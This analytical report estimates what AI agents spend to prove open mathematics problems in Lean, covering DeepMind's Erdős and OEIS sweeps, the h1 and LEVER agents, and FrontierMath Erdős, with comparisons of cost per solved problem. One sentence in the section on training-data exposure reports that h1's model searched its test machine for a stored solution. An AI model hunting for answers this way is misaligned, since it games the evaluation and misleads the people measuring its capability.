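full cost = (9 × S + 344 × F) / 9 = S + 38.2 × F.

The correction for failures is the same as before, with a solve rate of 9/353. Each extra dollar in the average cost of a failed search adds about $38 to the cost of a solved statement. The published figure concerns the average cost of a success, which has little influence on the result because each extra dollar there adds only $1.

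The following scenarios all assume that a successful search cost $300 and count each statement as one search:

| Average cost of a failed search | Total for 353 searches | Full cost per solved statement |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4,420 | about $490 |
| $100 | $37,100 | about $4,100 |
| $300 | $105,900 | about $11,800 |
| $1,000 | $346,700 | about $38,500 |
| $3,000 | $1,034,700 | about $115,000 |

If every search cost $300, each solved statement cost about $11,800. If failures cost $1,000 each, the figure was about $38,500. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly calculate that, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solved problem in their benchmark costs roughly $10,000.

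As the $5 row shows, the full cost would remain in the hundreds of dollars only if failed searches cost a few dollars each, about as little as the easiest of the nine proofs. This is implausible. If AlphaProof's estimated $60 applies to every search in the sweep, its share comes to about $21,000, or $2,350 per solved statement, before counting Gemini's tokens. The full cost was therefore almost certainly in the thousands of dollars at least.

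The upper end is harder to estimate. At about a dollar per episode, as in the invented example with 30 turns, a search that used all 3,000 episodes allowed per problem would cost about $3,000. Longer episodes would cost more. The total depends on how many of the 344 unsuccessful searches came near the limit, which DeepMind's preprint doesn't report.

Running time offers another way to judge the scenarios. Suppose a successful search costs $300 and takes 12 hours, or $25 an hour. A failed search that spends at the same rate and stops after 48 hours, the limit in the reruns, would cost $1,200. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the $1,000 scenario could hold if failed searches ran longer than successful ones at the same hourly cost.

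There may also have been more than 353 searches. The amended version of 741(i) presumably required an extra one. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention that the agent originally found several proofs of 12(ii), so DeepMind may have run it on some statements more than once. A few extra searches would hardly change the total, but repeating all of them would roughly double it.

The cost per solved problem also depends on how solved problems are counted. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the numbered problems (26, 125, 152 and 846) to have been resolved without qualification. In the $300 scenario, the same total works out to about $26,500 per problem for those four, or about $15,100 for the seven catalogue entries. The $11,800 figure is per formal statement, the unit DeepMind also uses to count its 353 attempts.

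The same gap exists in DeepMind's other sweep, over 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Adamczewski reports a private estimate from the AlphaProof Nexus team of about $10 per solved conjecture, with the hardest few costing up to about $50. The system solved 44, so there were about ten failures for each success. Counting failures, each solved conjecture would cost about $520 if a failed search cost $50, or about $110 if it cost $10. Failures therefore probably account for most of the total cost, even in this easier collection.

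### A price for reproducing known proofs

The cost per success is most useful to someone who already knows that the system can solve a problem. For example, a research group checking whether DeepMind's method works could choose one of the nine solved problems and, in most cases, budget a few hundred dollars. It would need a larger budget for Problem 125 and a much larger one for Problem 152.

Moalla and colleagues ran such a test with their own agent, h1. They reconstructed the tasks for six of the statements from DeepMind's public files, removed the proofs, and ran h1 on each task 16 times without internet access. It proved five of the six, at costs an outside customer could afford. On the sixth, Erdős problem 125, all 16 attempts ended because Lean repeatedly timed out. For the other five, at least, a price in the low hundreds of dollars does not require access to DeepMind's internal software.

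The figure also helps compare agents on a fixed set of problems, if solve rates are shown next to it. Without them, an agent that finds a proof quickly once and then fails nine times can look cheaper than one that succeeds every time at a slightly higher cost.

For a new open problem, the figure covers only the final, successful attempt. The total cost also depends on the chance of success, which the customer does not know in advance. If each attempt costs $300, a problem with a 25% solve rate costs an average of $1,200 to prove. At the sweep's rate of 2.5%, finding one solvable problem and proving it costs almost ten times as much. A mathematician who can recognise the more promising problems beforehand could save far more than a discount on tokens would. Repeating the search does not help with a problem the system cannot solve, and a failed attempt does not show whether the next one would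 succeed.

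## Which designs and models make a proof cheaper?

DeepMind used its most elaborate agent for the sweep because simpler ones had done poorly on competition problems during planning. Reruns on the nine solved statements suggest that a simpler agent would have been cheaper for most of them. The basic agent, which has only Gemini and Lean's feedback, also proved all nine. Other groups have since lowered the cost further with better tools and newer models.

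### Four agents on the same nine statements

The table shows how often each design succeeded in ten tries, each with ten subagents. For agents A and B, a try is a group of ten independent subagents.

| Statement | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with shared pool | D: full-featured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12(ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138, variant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
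| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741(i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

All four agents succeeded every time on the other two statements, 26 and 741(ii). Over all 90 tries, the basic agent succeeded 79 times and the full-featured agent 72 times.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on Problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other problems in their main comparison. Running times followed a similar pattern. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference, except on Problems 12(ii) and 125, where it lowered the cost.

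These costs cover only successful tries, so they understate the differences on the two hardest problems. On Problem 125, the basic agent failed nine times for each success and the full-featured agent failed once. On Problem 152, the full-featured agent failed nine times for each success and the basic agent failed once for every four successes. DeepMind writes in its abstract that the basic agent cost more on the hardest problems, but this isn't true of Problem 152, the hardest problem for the full-featured agent.

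On Problem 125, AlphaProof and the shared pool seem to have helped mainly in combination. Agent B, with only AlphaProof, succeeded twice; agent C, with only the pool, never succeeded; and agent D, with both, succeeded five times. These numbers are small, but agent C also did worst overall. The pool needs several subagents to be useful. When DeepMind ran the full-featured agent with a single subagent, it did worse than the basic agent. On the easier problems, it was more efficient with three or six subagents than with ten, but it was no better on the hardest.

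The choice of problems favours the full-featured agent, because it had already solved all nine statements. The test leaves out any statement that only the basic agent can prove. DeepMind has not reported a run of the basic agent on the other 344 statements, so nobody knows how many of them it would solve. At the solve rates in the table, a new run on the nine would produce 7.9 proofs on average with the basic agent and 7.2 with the full-featured one.

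Tsoukalas and colleagues call the basic agent's performance surprising. They attribute it to improvements in language models since they planned the sweep, and to Lean's error messages, which keep the model's reasoning tied to what it can prove. They expect the full-featured agent's advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve.

### Cheap tokens and cheap proofs

The cheaper models DeepMind tried solved none of the nine problems. It ran the basic agent with Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose tokens cost a quarter as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also tried Flash with AlphaProof as a tool. Each version had 100 subagents and 24 hours. AlphaProof on its own had also failed on all nine.

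A simple formula shows why the price of a token is a poor guide. If failed attempts count,

cost per proof = tokens per attempt × average price per token / solve rate.

A model at a quarter of the price saves money only if using more tokens or failing more often doesn't cancel the savings. Flash solved none of the nine statements, so no discount would have made it a cheaper way to prove them.

Spending more on each step can also lower the total cost. Moalla and colleagues ran their agent, h1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 Putnam problems at different levels of reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high increased the number of problems solved from 89 to 99 and cut the average cost per problem, including failures, from $20.63 to $5.34. The model wrote more before each edit but needed far fewer edits, each of which Lean had to check.

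Cheap models do much better on routine mathematics. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that uses AI agents to translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects, such as a proof of the finite Ramsey theorem. The last column of the table divides each model's total spending, including failures, by the number of lemmas it solved.

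| Model | Output price per million tokens | Lemmas solved | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.27 | 47 | $0.041 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | $2.08 | 52 | $0.080 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | $4.17 | 51 | $0.162 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.22 | 45 | $0.218 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4.00 | 49 | $0.398 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15.00 | 51 | $0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 49 | $0.526 |

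The most expensive model's output costs 93 times as much per token as the cheapest one's, but its solved lemmas cost only 13 times as much. Kimi K2.6 costs about a third as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for new input and about a quarter as much for output, yet its lemmas cost almost the same. Kimi must have used more tokens or saved less from cached input. Kimi and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro have similar output prices, but Kimi's lemmas cost about two and a half times as much.

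With a single attempt per lemma, the differences in solve rate are too small to rank the models. Their costs differ enough that Asher and colleagues send routine proofs to inexpensive models and use a more capable one to coordinate the work. Similarly, in AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini hands small gaps to AlphaProof.

### The h1 agent

The h1 study tests "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. DeepMind organises its proof search with a shared pool, raters and a selection rule, all designed by people. Moalla and colleagues asked whether a simple loop with the same model could do as well without them.

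In h1, a single copy of the model edits a Lean file over many turns and sees Lean's response to each edit. When it submits the file or reaches its turn limit, SafeVerify checks the result. If the check fails, a second call to a language model summarises what the first model has proved and where it got stuck, and the first model uses this summary to continue from the same file. DeepMind's basic agent works in much the same way, but h1 has more tools. It can search Mathlib by description, by name or by the form of a statement, look up definitions, and test a few lines of Lean without changing the main file.

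The table compares the agents on statements 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 138 and 152. All of them used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agent | Solve rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| DeepMind's basic agent, three subagents | 75.4% | $191 |
| DeepMind's full-featured agent, ten subagents | 76% | $317 |

The $317 does not include AlphaProof. The table also leaves out Problem 125, on which all sixteen h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts. Moalla and colleagues attribute the timeouts to h1's connection to Lean, not to the model's mathematics, but the attempts still produced no proof. With Problem 125 included, the solve rate is 68.75% for h1 and 71.67% for the full-featured agent. A single subagent of DeepMind's basic agent has a solve rate of 35.67% on the same six statements. Since h1 and the basic agent use the same model in similar loops, the details of the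 software evidently have a large effect on the solve rate.

#### Caching

One of those details is how often the model can reread old text at the cached price. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another simple agent, which writes out the complete proof again after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase 18. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the average token use was:

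| | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, millions of tokens | 4.24 | 23.13 |
| Share of input from the cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
| Output, millions of tokens | 5.97 | 0.63 |
| Cost at Google's prices | about $20 | about $5.25 |

The dollar amounts are based on Google's prices for Gemini 3 Flash. Overall, h1 used more than twice as many tokens as AxProverBase but cost about a quarter as much, because most of its tokens were cheap rereading and few were expensive output. On one 1972 Putnam problem, AxProverBase spent $20.01 on 287 versions of the proof, 175 of which failed because they tried to load a nonexistent library file. With h1, the same problem took 20 small edits and cost $0.15.

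A model can reread earlier turns more cheaply if it continues the same conversation, but it works less well as the conversation grows. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns h1 took before it summarised its progress and started a new conversation. On the Putnam problems, it solved 50 when it summarised after every turn, 72 when it summarised every ten turns and 60 when it summarised every 200 turns. Summarising after every turn also roughly doubled the cost per solved problem, because the model could hardly use the cache.

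#### Search tools and persistence

Without the search and testing tools, h1 solved 49 of the Putnam problems instead of 69. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of a doctoral exam or above, it solved 49 instead of 63. Adding back any one of the search tools, or the ability to test short pieces of Lean, restored most of the loss. With any one tool removed from the full set, h1 solved at most four fewer problems, so having some way to look things up mattered more than having a particular tool.

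Detailed instructions also helped, especially on open problems. They explain the tools, forbid changes to the theorem and tell the model not to give up because a problem is unsolved. The model that writes the summaries must not repeat any claim that the problem is too hard. On the six Erdős statements, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with the same $150 limit on each attempt.

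#### One long attempt or several short ones

A customer with a fixed budget can let one attempt run longer or start several. On the five statements, a single h1 attempt reached its 82.5% solve rate at $138, failures included, while three parallel attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. Within one attempt, the model can abandon a failed approach and keep what it has learned, which a new attempt would have to rediscover.

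Repeated attempts are useful when one attempt is not likely enough to succeed. On Problem 152, six parallel attempts reached a solve rate of 94.2% at an average cost of $535. The best setup varies by problem and is hard to know in advance.

The cheapest search may take longer. On the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, h1 with GPT-5.2 cost $565 and ran for 9,636 minutes. Numina-Lean-Agent, a more elaborate system, solved the same twelve in 3,889 minutes with a budget of up to $1,800. It combined several models, and may have finished sooner simply because some of them were faster.

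#### Limits of the comparison

The five statements are a narrow test. The comparison includes only statements that every agent in the table solved at least once, which excludes Problem 125, where DeepMind's design did best. Moalla and colleagues also compared versions of their instructions on the same Erdős statements, so h1 may do somewhat worse on problems not used during its development. The results also provide little evidence of how h1 would compare on the 344 statements that DeepMind's agent failed to prove, which account for most of the cost of a sweep.

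Elaborate designs seem to do better on the occasional hard problem. MerLean, which breaks theorems into smaller pieces, took just over three hours to prove the group theory result that h1 had failed to prove in eleven attempts costing $6,000. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.7. When Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved the theorem too. Of the 23 theorems in the full set, MerLean with Opus 4.7 proved ten at $118 per success, and h1 with the same model proved nine at $44.

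### Choosing what to spend money on

None of these agents uses price to choose what to try next. DeepMind's raters evaluate how promising a partial proof is, regardless of the cost of finishing it. Two groups have built other agents that estimate the cost as they work.

Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, added a controller that uses the failed attempts so far to estimate how likely another attempt is to succeed and how much it would cost. It then decides whether to continue or to break the problem down differently. On part of PutnamBench, a collection of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, this lowered the average cost by 28.2% without reducing performance.

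*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) continues its search with whichever proof plan looks cheapest to finish. A theorem may have several possible plans, each with its own subgoals, and a language model estimates the cost of each open subgoal. A plan's cost is the sum of its subgoals' costs, because all of them need proofs. If a subgoal can be proved in several ways, its cost is that of the cheapest.

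Suppose one plan has two subgoals estimated to cost 10 and 30 cents, and another has a single subgoal estimated to cost 25 cents. The search starts with the second plan. If an attempt on its subgoal fails and the estimate rises to 50 cents, the search switches to the first plan, which is estimated to cost 40 cents. The money already spent doesn't affect the choice, because it is gone whichever plan the search follows.

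LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 Putnam problems at an average cost of $0.95, with a budget of $3 per problem. An agent using the same DeepSeek model in one long conversation solved 80.0% at $1.44. LEVER used less than half as many input tokens because each subgoal had its own shorter conversation.

The 34% saving depends partly on an assumption about caching. The single-conversation agent got 93.7% of its input from the cache and LEVER got 86.2%, but Jain and colleagues priced both at 90% to separate the effect of the search method from that of caching. At DeepSeek's prices, the actual rates would make LEVER's average input token about 1.8 times as expensive as the other agent's, which would cancel most of the saving on input. LEVER's higher solve rate is harder to attribute to the caching assumption, although it also depends on which proofs fit within $3 after the adjustment.

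Both groups tested their methods on problems with known solutions, where most attempts succeed. In DeepMind's sweep, 344 of 353 searches failed, so an agent that recognised hopeless searches early could save much more than a third. To do that, it would need to estimate reliably whether a search will succeed on open problems, where it has few successes to learn from.

### Token prices, models and harnesses

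A proof can become cheaper because tokens cost less, because a better model needs fewer of them, or because a better harness makes better use of the same model. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, feedback and rules for continuing. Separating these effects requires using the same problems and changing one factor at a time.

Moalla and colleagues used 100 research conjectures with known solutions from the Formal Conjectures repository. DeepMind's prover agent had solved 66 of them with a limit of $100 per problem. With h1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a limit of $25 per problem was enough to solve 66. With h1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, a limit of less than $9 was enough.

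The drop from $100 to $25 is mostly due to the harness, if DeepMind's agent also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Moalla and colleagues presume. This drop may overstate the improvement, because $25 is the lowest limit at which h1 reached 66, whereas DeepMind published only its result at $100 and might have reached 66 with less. The drop from $25 to $9 is due to the model, since the harness stayed the same and GPT-5.6 Sol costs two and a half times as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Assuming a similar mix of input and output, GPT-5.6 Sol must have proved the costliest of the 66 with roughly a seventh of the tokens.

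Lower token prices explain little of the decline in 2026. In the prices Moalla and colleagues used, OpenAI's output price rose from $14 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 to $30 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4.5 and the next three versions, and Google's September price for Gemini 3.1 Pro was the same as the one DeepMind had used in May. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens in April, but Jain and colleagues paid $0.66 for a later version.

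Customers could still pay less per token by switching to a cheaper model once one was good enough. On the 100 conjectures, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 64, two fewer than DeepMind's agent, at $4.89 per problem. DeepSeek's output tokens cost about a fortieth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The cheaper model was almost good enough on these conjectures, unlike Gemini Flash on the nine Erdős statements.

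### Solutions in the training data

A newer model may also prove an old conjecture cheaply because its training data included a proof. Solutions to all 100 conjectures were available before the test, and AI companies rarely disclose their training data. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much this affected their results.

Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, describe degrees of exposure, from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research. DeepMind's proofs for Problems 12 and 846 lie somewhere in between, because existing papers already contained most of what they needed. Fixed problems and budgets make models easier to compare, but they do not remove exposure, which grows as a benchmark ages.

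This doubt applies less to the h1 results on the Erdős statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally found the proofs for DeepMind, so it cannot have learned from DeepMind's release of them unless Google retrained it under the same name. In some h1 attempts, the model, which had no internet access, searched the test computer for a stored solution, but there was none.

The six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad are a cleaner test of newer models because the contest took place in July, after both models in this table had been trained. Every combination of design and model solved all six.

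| Harness and model | Output price per million tokens | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | $54.37 |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $21.23 |
| h1, GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $8.33 |

Changing the model within h1 cut the cost of a proof by a factor of about 6.5, even though the new model's tokens cost more. Replacing Humanfia with h1 and keeping the same model cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5. Humanfia is also a simple harness, but it starts each round in a new session and loses the earlier conversation. The sample is small, at six competition problems, but neither saving can come from published solutions or cheaper tokens.

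This kind of test is no longer possible for new models on the nine Erdős statements, because any model trained since DeepMind published its proofs in May 2026 may have the proofs in its training data. If such a model proves Problem 125 for a few dollars, the price will partly reflect how easily it can reproduce a known argument.

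## What have large sweeps of open problems found, and at what cost?

No model can have learned the proof of a problem that is still open. A run over many open problems also shows what failures cost if the organisers publish the number of attempts and the bill, but few do. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is the best-documented sweep so far.

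### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Bloom chose the 68 questions from the 652 problems that his site listed as open in August 2026. He picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before.

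Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run at roughly $20,000 for 68 attempts at $300 each, or $10,000 per solved problem. The actual cost was higher, because the 65 failed attempts overran the $300 limit and cost about $36,000 in total. The model also disproved Problem 1 for $405, which didn't count towards its score because it was over the limit. Including that result, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or a little over $12,000 each.

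The other four models used up their budgets on every problem and solved none. At $300 per attempt, this cost about $82,000. A customer who had to try all five models to find the one that worked would have paid about $100,000 for two solutions.

### What further attempts bought

Epoch AI also reran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. These attempts brought the number of solved problems to five, but they don't count as a benchmark score because some problems got more attempts than others. Three of the five concern graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

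| Problem | The question in plain words | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of a set of n positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | However slowly a limit f(n) grows, is there a graph that needs infinitely many colours, although removing f(n) edges makes any n of its vertices bipartite? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
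| 126 | Take all sums of two different members of a set of n numbers. Does the number of primes that divide at least one of these sums grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every graph with n ≥ k vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contain every tree with k vertices? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a bipartite graph such that the most edges n vertices can have without containing it grows like n to the power α? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

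All the attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went to problems the model never solved, including 172 attempts at 56 of them. Increasing the number of solved problems from two to five cost roughly another $180,000.

The price of a solution is a poor measure of its importance. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, and the proof that cost $363 is surprisingly short. For every possible ordering of the n vertices, it counts the edges that leave the first vertex. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to 2m × (n − 1)!. Induction shows that the total can be larger than (k − 2) × n! only if the graph contains a given tree on k vertices. A graph without the tree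 therefore has at most (k − 2)n/2 edges, which is the conjecture. The same model failed to find this argument in two of its three attempts.

The list has since shrunk much faster. On the benchmark's page, Epoch AI counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs accounts for many of the 17.

### Other large runs

Few other groups have disclosed as much. DeepMind's second sweep with AlphaProof Nexus used conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and Epoch AI later ran ordinary language models on the same set. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run over 700 Erdős problems with Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that writes its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Moalla and colleagues tried their agent h1 on 236 open statements from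 Formal Conjectures. OpenAI published two batches of results in August and October 2026.

| Run | How the problems were chosen | Tried | Solved | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős | All open Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures | 353 | 9 | A few hundred dollars per success |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | Bloom's choice of important, hard problems | 68 | 2 | About $20,000 at the intended limit |
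| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | Gemini's choice from 2,649 conjectures | 492 | 44 | About $10 per success |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 492 | 492 | 147 | $10 per success, with a $50 limit |
| Aletheia, Erdős | All problems listed as open | 700 | 4 | No dollar figure |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | Open statements from Formal Conjectures | 236 | 8 | No total |
| OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 | Not disclosed |
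| OpenAI, October | A large set of open problems | About 4,000 | 372, including partial progress | Reports conflict |

#### What the counts include

"Solved" means something different in almost every row. Aletheia's 700 searches in December 2025 produced 212 answers that its own checker flagged as potentially correct. Mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them as right or wrong, and found 137 of those fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a reading Erdős hadn't intended, which often made the question trivial. Thirteen answered the intended question, but for nine of those the answer was already in the literature.

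That leaves four new answers, or 0.6% of the problems tried. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also counts four, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five. The fifth is probably Problem 935, which Feng and colleagues classify as a rediscovery but also include in their list of new solutions. Their experts judged that none of the new answers would make a research paper on its own, although a generalisation of one, Problem 1051, did lead to a paper.

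Of the eight results from h1, two are variants of Erdős problems, three concern integer sequences, two concern graphs and one concerns quantum states. Moalla and colleagues had to correct the formal statements of both graph conjectures before h1 proved them.

The OEIS figure depends heavily on which conjectures were selected. Gemini selected 500 as non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof, and DeepMind dropped eight for technical reasons. To guard against misformalisation, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first terms of the sequence before attempting a conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues report 44 proofs that passed manual review, or 9% of the conjectures tried, although Adamczewski found only 38 in DeepMind's public repository. If none of the conjectures that Gemini did not select were provable, the rate for the full collection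 of 2,649 would be 1.7%.

OpenAI's ten August results, which include several Erdős problems, came from its then unreleased model Astra, and all have Lean proofs. Adamczewski points out that announcements of this kind don't disclose which problems the company tried, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or an average cost.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that the October release included solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The resulting rate of about 9.3% includes partial progress, which DeepMind's and Epoch AI's counts leave out.

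#### What the bills show

The OEIS runs allow a rough estimate of the cost per solved problem, including failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures at an average of $10 each. If each of the other 345 attempts used its full $50, the run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solved conjecture. This is far below the $10,000 for FrontierMath Erdős, but almost 13 times the $10 average for successful attempts.

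Each additional proof costs more as the spending limit rises. Adamczewski found that the share of solved conjectures rises by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, raising the limit from $50 to $200 per conjecture would add about six points, or 30 of the 492 conjectures. More than 300 conjectures would use up the extra $150 without being solved, so the additional proofs would cost about $1,600 each. Adamczewski projects a more favourable 216 solved conjectures with a $200 limit, but bases this on the best result on a random sample of 100, which a newer model achieved.

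Secondary reports disagree on whether OpenAI's $2,000 figure for the October release was the cost per problem or the total. A $2,000 total would be 50 cents for each of the 4,000 problems tried, which is hard to believe because GPT-6 Astra's cheapest solution in Epoch AI's attempts cost $47. At $2,000 for every problem tried, the run would have cost about $8 million, or $21,500 for each of the 372 problems. If the $2,000 applies only to those 372, it leaves out the cost of the failures, as DeepMind's figure does.

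### Why a success rate doesn't carry over

The 2.5% success rate from DeepMind's sweep doesn't predict how the next collection will go, because results so far have varied widely between collections. The same DeepMind system solved 2.5% of the Erdős statements and 9% of the OEIS conjectures. The difference was larger for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which each solved more than 40 of 100 OEIS conjectures with $200 per conjecture but none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 per problem.

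#### Past attention

Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had remained open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known about Erdős's question. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test used to select China's Olympiad team.

Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably had little attention too. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry lists no links or references. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the set, so the success rate partly measures how well AI handles his kind of conjecture. Specialists have worked on most of Bloom's 68 problems for decades, so a quick machine search is less likely to find something they overlooked.

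#### Fit with Lean's library

A model working in Lean can cite only results that someone has already formalised, and has to prove everything else itself. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. A search with a $300 limit could find the mathematical idea of such a proof but reach the limit before formalising it.

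Success rates from Lean sweeps depend on the subject. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that their agents succeed mostly in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. A collection from a field that Mathlib covers poorly could yield far fewer proofs, even if its problems were no harder for a mathematician. Working in ordinary language avoids this limit, but people then have to check the answers. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so a sweep that accepted only Lean proofs would have missed more than half of them.

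#### Loss of the easy problems

Each sweep removes the problems that were easiest for its system, so the next sweep of the same collection starts with a harder set and has a lower success rate unless the system has improved.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a collection has 100 problems that the system solves half the time and 900 that it solves 1% of the time. Every search costs $300, whether or not it succeeds, and each sweep covers only the problems still open.

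| Sweep | Problems tried | Expected solutions | Success rate | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% | $5,100 |
| Second | 941 | 34 | 3.6% | $8,300 |
| Third | 907 | 21 | 2.4% | $12,800 |

The cost per solved problem more than doubles by the third sweep, although the system and its prices stay the same. Someone who budgeted for the third sweep using the first sweep's success rate would expect 54 solutions but get 21.

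Bloom's catalogue is changing in a similar way. When Feng and colleagues wrote in early 2026, it had 1,179 problems, of which 696 were unsolved. By September it had grown to 1,217 problems, but only 652 were unsolved. Not all of the drop is due to AI, since some solutions turned up in old papers. A sweep in 2027 will cover a different set of problems from the one DeepMind faced in February 2026, even if the website and numbering are the same.

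Better models have the opposite effect, raising the success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of Bloom's 68 problems at the official limit, but two months later 17 had been solved. An old success rate can therefore be too high or too low for a new sweep, depending on how quickly models improved in between.

### A two-stage budget for 1,000 problems

Anyone planning a sweep of a new collection has to set a budget without knowing the success rate. One way to limit the risk is to spend a little on every problem first, and then a lot on the few that look promising. The following example uses 1,000 problems, with assumed success rates and average costs.

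In the first stage, every problem gets a search with a $50 limit. Assume that 30 searches succeed, at an average of $20, and that the other 970 use the full $50. The stage costs

30 × $20 + 970 × $50 = $49,100,

or about $1,640 per solved problem.

Assume further that 40 of the remaining 970 problems would yield to a search with a $1,000 limit, at an average of $400. The organisers don't know which 40. A failed search in the second stage costs the full $1,000, so the result depends on which problems get one:

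| Problems in the second stage | Solved in the second stage | Cost of the second stage | Cost per additional proof | Cost per proof, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 970 | 40 | $946,000 | $23,650 | $14,200 |
| 100 at random | 4 | $97,600 | $24,400 | $4,300 |
| 100 from a fairly good selection | 10 | $94,000 | $9,400 | $3,600 |
| 100 from a very good selection | 20 | $88,000 | $4,400 | $2,700 |

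Choosing 100 problems at random lowers the total cost, but each additional proof still costs about as much as when all 970 are attempted. The cost per proof falls only if the selection favors solvable problems. Even with the very good selection, which captures half of the solvable problems in about a tenth of the collection, each proof costs more than twice as much as in the first stage. The second stage is worthwhile only if the harder results are worth that much more.

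The spending limit for a first stage has to suit the collection of problems. On the OEIS conjectures, $50 was enough for Claude Opus 4.8 to solve 30%. On Bloom's problems, only one of GPT-6 Astra's 14 successes cost less than $50, so a first stage limited to $50 would have missed the other 13. Ten of the 14 cost less than $300.

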